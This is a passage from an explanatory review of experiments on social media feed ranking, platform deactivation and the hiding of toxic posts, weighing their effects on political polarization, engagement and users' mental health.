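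The number of outcomes is a more serious problem for the polarization result. Stray and colleagues registered ten primary outcomes and describe no correction for multiple testing. The fall in polarization has a P value of about 0.02. If the rankings had no effect and the ten outcomes were independent, there would be roughly a one in five chance of at least one result that strong. Under a strict correction, the fall in polarization would no longer be statistically significant, but the decline in reported experience would be. However, there was already a reason to focus on polarization, because four of the five rankings were designed to reduce it. The estimates for all five rankings also point in the same direction, although they are not independent because they share a control group.

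The evidence is weaker still for Facebook and Reddit alone. Among participants who had not used X before the rankings changed, polarization fell by 0.015 SD, which was not statistically significant. But heavy X users do not explain the overall result, which stayed at 0.027 SD when the researchers excluded people who had used X for more than five minutes a week.

### Do these results conflict with the 2020 experiments?

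The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's blog post announcing the results, *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, says the difference from the 2020 findings is most likely due to testing different algorithms. That may be right, but there might be no difference to explain, because earlier experiments could have missed an effect as small as 0.027 SD.

| Experiment | Change to the feed | Estimated effect | 95% confidence interval |
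|---|---|---|---|
| Nyhan and colleagues | Fewer like-minded posts | No significant change in polarization | Effects of 0.12 SD or more ruled out |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Ranking switched on | −0.004 SD, partisanship and affective polarization combined | About −0.04 to 0.03 SD |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Ranking switched off | 0.002 SD, same measure | About −0.03 to 0.03 SD |
| Piccardi and colleagues | Hostile posts moved down | Other party rated 2.1 degrees warmer | 0.2 to 4.1 degrees |
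| Piccardi and colleagues | Hostile posts added | Other party rated 2.5 degrees colder | 0.2 to 4.8 degrees |
| Stray and colleagues | Five alternative rankings | Affective polarization down 0.027 SD | Fall of 0.003 to 0.051 SD |
| Stray and colleagues | Five alternative rankings | Gap between parties 1.5 degrees smaller | From 0.1 degrees larger to 3.0 smaller |

The intervals for Gauthier and Stray are calculated from their published P values and standard errors. The limit in the table for Nyhan and colleagues is over four times the fall of 0.027 SD that Stray and colleagues found, so it does not rule out a fall of that size, though their interval for affective polarization alone may be narrower. In Gauthier and colleagues' data, a fall of that size is within the interval for switching the ranking on and near the edge of the interval for switching it off. This comparison is rough because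 Gauthier and colleagues' measure also includes partisanship, which rarely changes in seven weeks.

The 1.5 degrees that Stray and colleagues found is a change in the gap between people's feelings about their own party and the other party. They describe it as similar to the 2.1 degrees in the earlier X experiment, but that was a change in feelings about the other party alone. People with altered feeds seem to have become a little warmer towards the other party and a little cooler towards their own, though neither change was significant. If each change made up about half of the 1.5 degrees, feelings towards the other party warmed by less than one degree. The five rankings may therefore have reduced hostility much less than moving hostile posts down did, which would be unsurprising because several of them did not target hostile posts.

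Switching off the ranking also removes much less hostility than a filter designed for the purpose. In 2020, the chronological feed cut the share of uncivil posts on Facebook by about 1.4 percentage points, while Piccardi and colleagues' filter removed hostile posts that made up nearly 10% of what people usually saw. If the effect on feelings were proportional, the chronological feed would have warmed them by about 0.3 degrees, less than any of these experiments could reliably detect. This estimate is rough, because the two studies defined hostility differently and the result from adding hostile posts suggests that effects are not proportional. But it shows how hostile posts could polarize people even though turning off the ranking has no detectable effect.

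Like the 2020 studies, these experiments could not measure how people who post would adapt to a new ranking. Stray and colleagues expect that this adaptation would make the effects larger if a whole platform changed its ranking.

### Do less hostile feeds cost engagement?

The evidence is mixed on whether hostility keeps people on a platform, which would mean that a company loses business by reducing it. In their preprint, Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in time spent, likes or reposts, although the differences were in the direction expected if hostile posts draw engagement. According to The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*, the version in *Science* found that people with less hostile feeds spent less time on X and liked fewer posts. *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues,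 2025) also found that hiding toxic posts reduced time spent and advertising views.

Stray and colleagues report that their rankings reduced daily use by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.20 minutes on Reddit but increased it by 0.32 minutes on X. The increase on X was roughly a tenth, since participants averaged only about three minutes a day there in a desktop browser. The researchers do not know why the effect differed between platforms.

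These totals may be wrong. The supplement gives almost the same figures for all five rankings together as for the two Uprank Bridging rankings alone, which suggests that the results for two rankings ended up in the table for five. A simple average of the five estimates gives a smaller rise on X, of about 0.13 minutes, and smaller falls of about 0.29 minutes on Facebook and 0.12 on Reddit. The directions are the same, but time on X dropped by a large amount under Diverse Approval despite the average rise.

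The ranking that promoted constructive posts and demoted toxic ones had the best results for a platform. It reduced polarization by 0.042 standard deviations and increased time on X by almost half a minute a day, without a significant decline in users' reported experience. However, it cut time on Facebook by 0.37 minutes. If the gain on X is real, X's own ranking was not maximizing the time users spent there.

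Compared with the control group, people with the Challenging Stereotypes ranking, which researchers designed to help users, liked, shared and otherwise interacted with posts about 11% more across the three platforms but reported worse experiences. This is some of the most direct experimental evidence that engagement can be a bad proxy for what users value.

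## Are people happier or less polarized after leaving Facebook and Instagram?

Unlike the experiments that changed people's feeds, deactivation experiments paid people to leave a platform entirely, so they measured the effect of the whole platform, including its ranking. In the two largest American ones, people who left Facebook for four to six weeks felt slightly better. Their feelings about the other party changed little, if at all, and only the earlier experiment found that partisans' policy views moved closer together.

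### Leaving for a month or more

Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020), in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, paid Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the US midterm elections of November 2018. Participants spent some of the extra time with family and friends and some watching television alone. They felt better and were less polarized, but knew less about the news. After the experiment, they used Facebook much less than before and would accept less money to give it up. Economists usually measure a service's value by that amount. Because it fell after a month away, the researchers suggest that it may overstate how much people gain from Facebook.

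Two of the same economists, Hunt Allcott and Matthew Gentzkow, then led a much larger experiment as part of the 2020 collaboration with Meta. It involved 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who had been spending more than 15 minutes a day on the platform. A random 27% were offered $150 to stay away for the six weeks before the presidential election, and the rest $25 to stay away for only the first week. Because everyone took a break, both groups saw themselves as part of a deactivation study and had less reason to give different answers to please the researchers.

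On a typical day in the last five weeks, 15–20% of the group that was supposed to be away used the platform anyway, compared with about 90% of the control group. The researchers adjusted for this, so the 2020 figures below estimate the effect of not using the platform at all for those five weeks.

| Outcome | Facebook, 2018 | Facebook, 2020 | Instagram, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affective polarization | −0.06 SD | −0.031 SD | −0.030 SD |
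| Issue polarization | −0.10 SD* | Within 0.04 SD of zero | Within 0.04 SD of zero |
| Wellbeing | +0.09 SD* | +0.060 SD* | +0.041 SD |

An asterisk marks results that were significant by the study's own standard.

### Why did only the 2018 experiment reduce polarization?

The two experiments' results on affective polarization are broadly compatible. The 2018 estimate was not significant, and it is just inside the 95% confidence interval for Facebook in 2020, which runs from a fall of 0.062 SD to almost zero. *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2024) reports a P value of 0.049 for the Facebook result, but it is not significant after the planned correction for testing many outcomes. The fall of 0.027 SD that Stray and colleagues found would not be significant after a strict correction either, so it would be inconsistent to treat it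 as a success for ranking and the slightly larger Facebook estimate as proof that leaving does nothing. If the Facebook estimate is right, leaving reverses about a year and a half of growth in affective polarization, which has risen by about 0.021 SD a year since 1978.

The results differ on issue polarization. Allcott and colleagues suggest that leaving Facebook may make less difference before a presidential election than before midterms, because people hear so much about politics elsewhere. They also suggest that the results could differ because the surveys asked about different issues. Chance is another possible explanation, since the 2018 experiment randomized only 2,897 people, and significant effects found in small experiments are more likely to be overestimates. Meta's emergency changes to the feed are a less likely explanation, because the drop in untrustworthy content that Bagchi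 and colleagues measured began around election day, when participants were getting their accounts back.

Average polarization can also stay the same when both parties move in the same direction. Leaving Facebook in 2020 increased issue polarization among strong Democrats and decreased it among strong Republicans, though the decrease was not significant. Both groups may therefore have moved towards Democratic positions. Leaving Facebook also shifted reported votes away from Trump, but the effect fell just short of the researchers' threshold for significance. These results are tentative, but they resemble Gauthier and colleagues' finding that turning on X's feed ranking moved opinions to the right.

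Leaving had clearer effects on what people knew and did. People who left Facebook scored 0.098 SD lower on recognizing recent news events. They may have become slightly better at telling true statements from misinformation (0.042 SD), but this was not significant after correction. Political participation fell by 0.167 SD among people who left Facebook and 0.090 SD among those who left Instagram, mostly because they posted less about politics and signed fewer online petitions. They were no less likely to vote.

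### How much happier did people become?

Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State*, combined answers to three questions about how often people had felt happy, depressed or anxious in the past four weeks into one score. Leaving Facebook improved the score by 0.060 SD, which would move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. Leaving Instagram improved it by 0.041 SD, but this effect was no longer significant after correction for multiple tests.

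These effects are small. Psychological treatments such as cognitive behavioral therapy and mindfulness improve wellbeing by an average of 0.27 SD. Leaving Facebook improved it about 22% as much, and leaving Instagram about 15% as much. But the control group's emotional state worsened by 0.07 to 0.09 SD around the election, and leaving Facebook offset more than half of that decline.

The largest Instagram effect was among women aged 18 to 24, who improved by 0.111 SD. The estimates for young men and for older users of both sexes were less than half as large. This fits public concern about Instagram and young women, but the researchers had not planned the comparison, and the differences between the four groups were not quite significant (P = 0.062). On Facebook, people over 35 benefited more than younger people. No one under 18 took part, so the experiment does not show how leaving either platform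 affects teenagers.

Fewer than 1% of the people Meta invited completed the study. Participants knew whether their break lasted one week or six, so some of the improvement could reflect what they expected a long break to do for them. The researchers checked whether the benefit came from avoiding election news, but it was not significantly larger among politically active people.

Smaller experiments have usually found larger benefits. Allcott and colleagues calculate an average improvement of 0.11 SD across seven earlier studies in which people gave up social media for at least a week. Analyses that pool more studies give mixed results:

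- Burnell, Meter and colleagues (2025), in *The effects of social media restriction*, found an improvement in wellbeing of 0.17 SD across 32 articles with 5,544 participants.
- *Effect of Social Media Constraints on Mental Health*, a 2026 preprint covering 35 experiments and 7,160 people, gives improvements of 0.22 SD for depressive symptoms, 0.19 SD for anxiety and 0.36 SD for wellbeing.
- *The effects of social media abstinence on affective well-being and life satisfaction* (2025) looked only at complete breaks. According to PsyPost, it found no significant effect on positive feelings, negative feelings or life satisfaction, and longer breaks worked no better than short ones.

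Researchers also disagree about how to interpret the same studies. In 2024 Ferguson pooled 27 experiments and concluded that the average effect was not statistically different from zero. Thrul, Devkota and colleagues reanalyzed that work in *Social Media Reduction or Abstinence Interventions Are Providing Mental Health Benefits* and objected that Ferguson had not examined whether the length of the intervention mattered.

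The 2020 experiment is probably a better guide than any of these averages. Its final survey included 31,282 people, more than four times as many as the 35 experiments in the 2026 preprint combined, and Meta's records showed who had stayed away. Small studies with disappointing results are also less likely to be published, which pushes pooled estimates up.

### What happens when a whole community joins?

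Deactivation experiments take individuals off a platform that their friends still use. In *Social Media and Mental Health*, Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022) instead studied whole communities, using Facebook's gradual spread across American colleges from 2004 to 2006. They matched the dates Facebook reached 775 colleges with a long-running survey of student health, then compared changes in students' answers at colleges that had just gained access with changes at colleges that didn't have it yet.

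Braghieri and colleagues found that Facebook's arrival at colleges worsened an index of students' mental health by 0.085 standard deviations, which they equate to a rise of 2 percentage points in the share of students with depression, from a baseline of 25%. The effects were stronger for students who might compare themselves unfavorably with their peers, such as those who lived off campus and missed social events there. The researchers therefore think social comparison was the main cause.

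Their method assumes that, without Facebook, mental health would have changed by the same amount at each college. Dean Eckles, a researcher who has worked for Facebook and Twitter, questions this in *thefacebook and mental health trends* (2023). Facebook reached elite universities such as Harvard first and many community colleges last. Students at the first group of colleges already had worse mental health than those at the last, by about as much as the effect that Braghieri and colleagues later attributed to Facebook. Without the first group, the estimated effect falls to 0.059 SD and is no longer statistically significant. It also loses significance without the last group.

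Braghieri and colleagues replied that the first group had Facebook for longest, so leaving it out could hide part of a real effect. They also compared students at the same college who had been exposed to Facebook for different lengths of time, which avoids comparing Harvard with community colleges. Eckles did not assess that analysis. The evidence therefore suggests harm, but it is weaker than evidence from a randomized experiment.

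Even if Facebook harmed these students, engagement ranking was not the cause, because Facebook did not yet have a feed. Students could still compare their social lives with other people's through profiles and lists of friends.

A platform can also make life worse for people who do not use it, if everyone around them does. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, by Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, reports experiments on TikTok and Instagram in which college students made choices with real stakes. Students benefited from both platforms by the standard measure, which takes other people's use as given. But the overall benefit was negative once the researchers counted the harm of being a non-user while others stayed. Large shares of active users would have preferred that the platform they used did not exist.

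Using a platform isn't reliable evidence of benefiting from it. A student might check Instagram every day mainly to avoid being left out, and a model trained on clicks and time spent would still score each visit as a success. Deactivation experiments may also understate how much people would gain if everyone left together, because participants left while their friends stayed.

### Why leaving a platform does not test its ranking

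Leaving Facebook removes the ranking, but it also removes friends' posts, groups, news and advertising, and frees up the time people spent on them. Some of these changes may make people happier and others less happy, and an experiment that makes them all at once measures only the net effect. If people are slightly happier after leaving, it could be because the ranking was harming them and contact with friends only partly offset the harm. It could also be because they see fewer holiday photos, which a chronological feed would show too.

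The effect of leaving also depends on what people do instead. In 2020, some participants let the researchers track their phones. People who left Facebook spent 37 fewer minutes a day on its app, but their total time on apps fell by only 9 minutes. People who left Instagram spent 20 fewer minutes a day on it, with no significant fall in total app time. They spent more time on apps such as TikTok, YouTube, Snapchat and Twitter, and in web browsers. Many of them had replaced one engagement-ranked feed with others. If ranking does similar harm on all of these platforms, much of that harm would not show up in the experiment's results.

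Experiments that change only the feed are a better test of ranking than experiments in which people leave the platform. Gauthier and colleagues and Stray and colleagues ran feed experiments, and neither team found a significant effect on wellbeing.

### Does hiding toxic posts make people feel better?

Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026), in *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, hid hostile posts from people for six weeks and found that their mental health got worse. Hiding them should have helped if ranking makes people unhappy by showing them more hostile posts.

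The study used a browser extension that worked on Facebook, X and Reddit. It scored posts and comments with Perspective, a Google tool that predicts what share of people would call a text toxic, meaning rude, disrespectful or likely to make someone leave the discussion. For the treatment group, 60% of participants, the extension hid everything that scored above 0.33. Another 20% saw their normal feeds. For the remaining 20%, the extension hid posts and comments at random, at about the same rate as in the treatment group. Comparing the treatment group with this last group separates the effect of losing toxic posts from the effect of having a thinner or more disjointed feed.

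Hiding toxic content raised symptoms of anxiety and depression by 0.15 SD on standard screening questionnaires (95% confidence interval about 0.05 to 0.25). Hiding content at random had no such effect, and the increase was 0.20 SD when compared with the random-hiding group alone. The results were similar during the 2024 election campaign and in a second round of the experiment in 2025. Symptoms were still elevated after twelve weeks.

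The researchers attribute the effect mainly to loneliness, which rose by 0.34 SD. Toxic posts often come from people a user knows, or are part of arguments that the user's friends are following, so hiding them can cut the user off from the conversation. The effect was larger for people whose feeds contained more posts from peers, which supports this explanation. It was 0.17 SD among heavy Facebook users and 0.21 SD among heavy X users, but only 0.01 SD among heavy Reddit users, who mostly follow topics rather than people. Participants also rated themselves less favorably compared with others, perhaps because they saw fewer people behaving badly.

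The study has several limitations. The main analysis included only 664 of the 1,394 people who enrolled, although dropout was unrelated to treatment. The extension worked only on desktop computers, so participants could still see toxic posts on their phones. The researchers added the loneliness questions after the first round's six-week survey, so the evidence for their explanation comes from a smaller sample than the main result.

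The 12-percentage-point rise in the share of people with at least moderate symptoms of anxiety or depression is also surprisingly large. If symptoms followed a bell curve and everyone's rose by 0.15 SD, at most about 6% of people would cross any one cutoff. Some of the gap arises because people could cross the cutoff for either condition, but the filter may also have affected some people much more than others, or the estimate may be too high by chance.

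People who left Facebook felt slightly better, which is hard to reconcile with some of the other experiments. The closest comparison is Stray and colleagues' experiment, in which a ranking that promoted constructive posts and demoted toxic ones had no significant effect on wellbeing. People could still see toxic posts if they scrolled far enough, so the ranking may not have reduced their exposure as much as leaving Facebook does. Leaving may also remove something worse than toxic posts, such as unfavorable comparisons with other people. Piccardi and colleagues found that people felt less angry when hostile political posts appeared further down their feeds, but they measured passing emotions rather than symptoms of illness.

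The experiment does not show whether engagement ranking itself is good or bad for mental health, because the extension filtered feeds that the platforms had already ranked. But it weakens the assumption that people gain nothing from the hostile posts they engage with. Some of the same researchers had earlier found that hiding toxic posts reduced the time people spent on social media. Before the posts were hidden, people may have spent part of that time keeping up with their friends.
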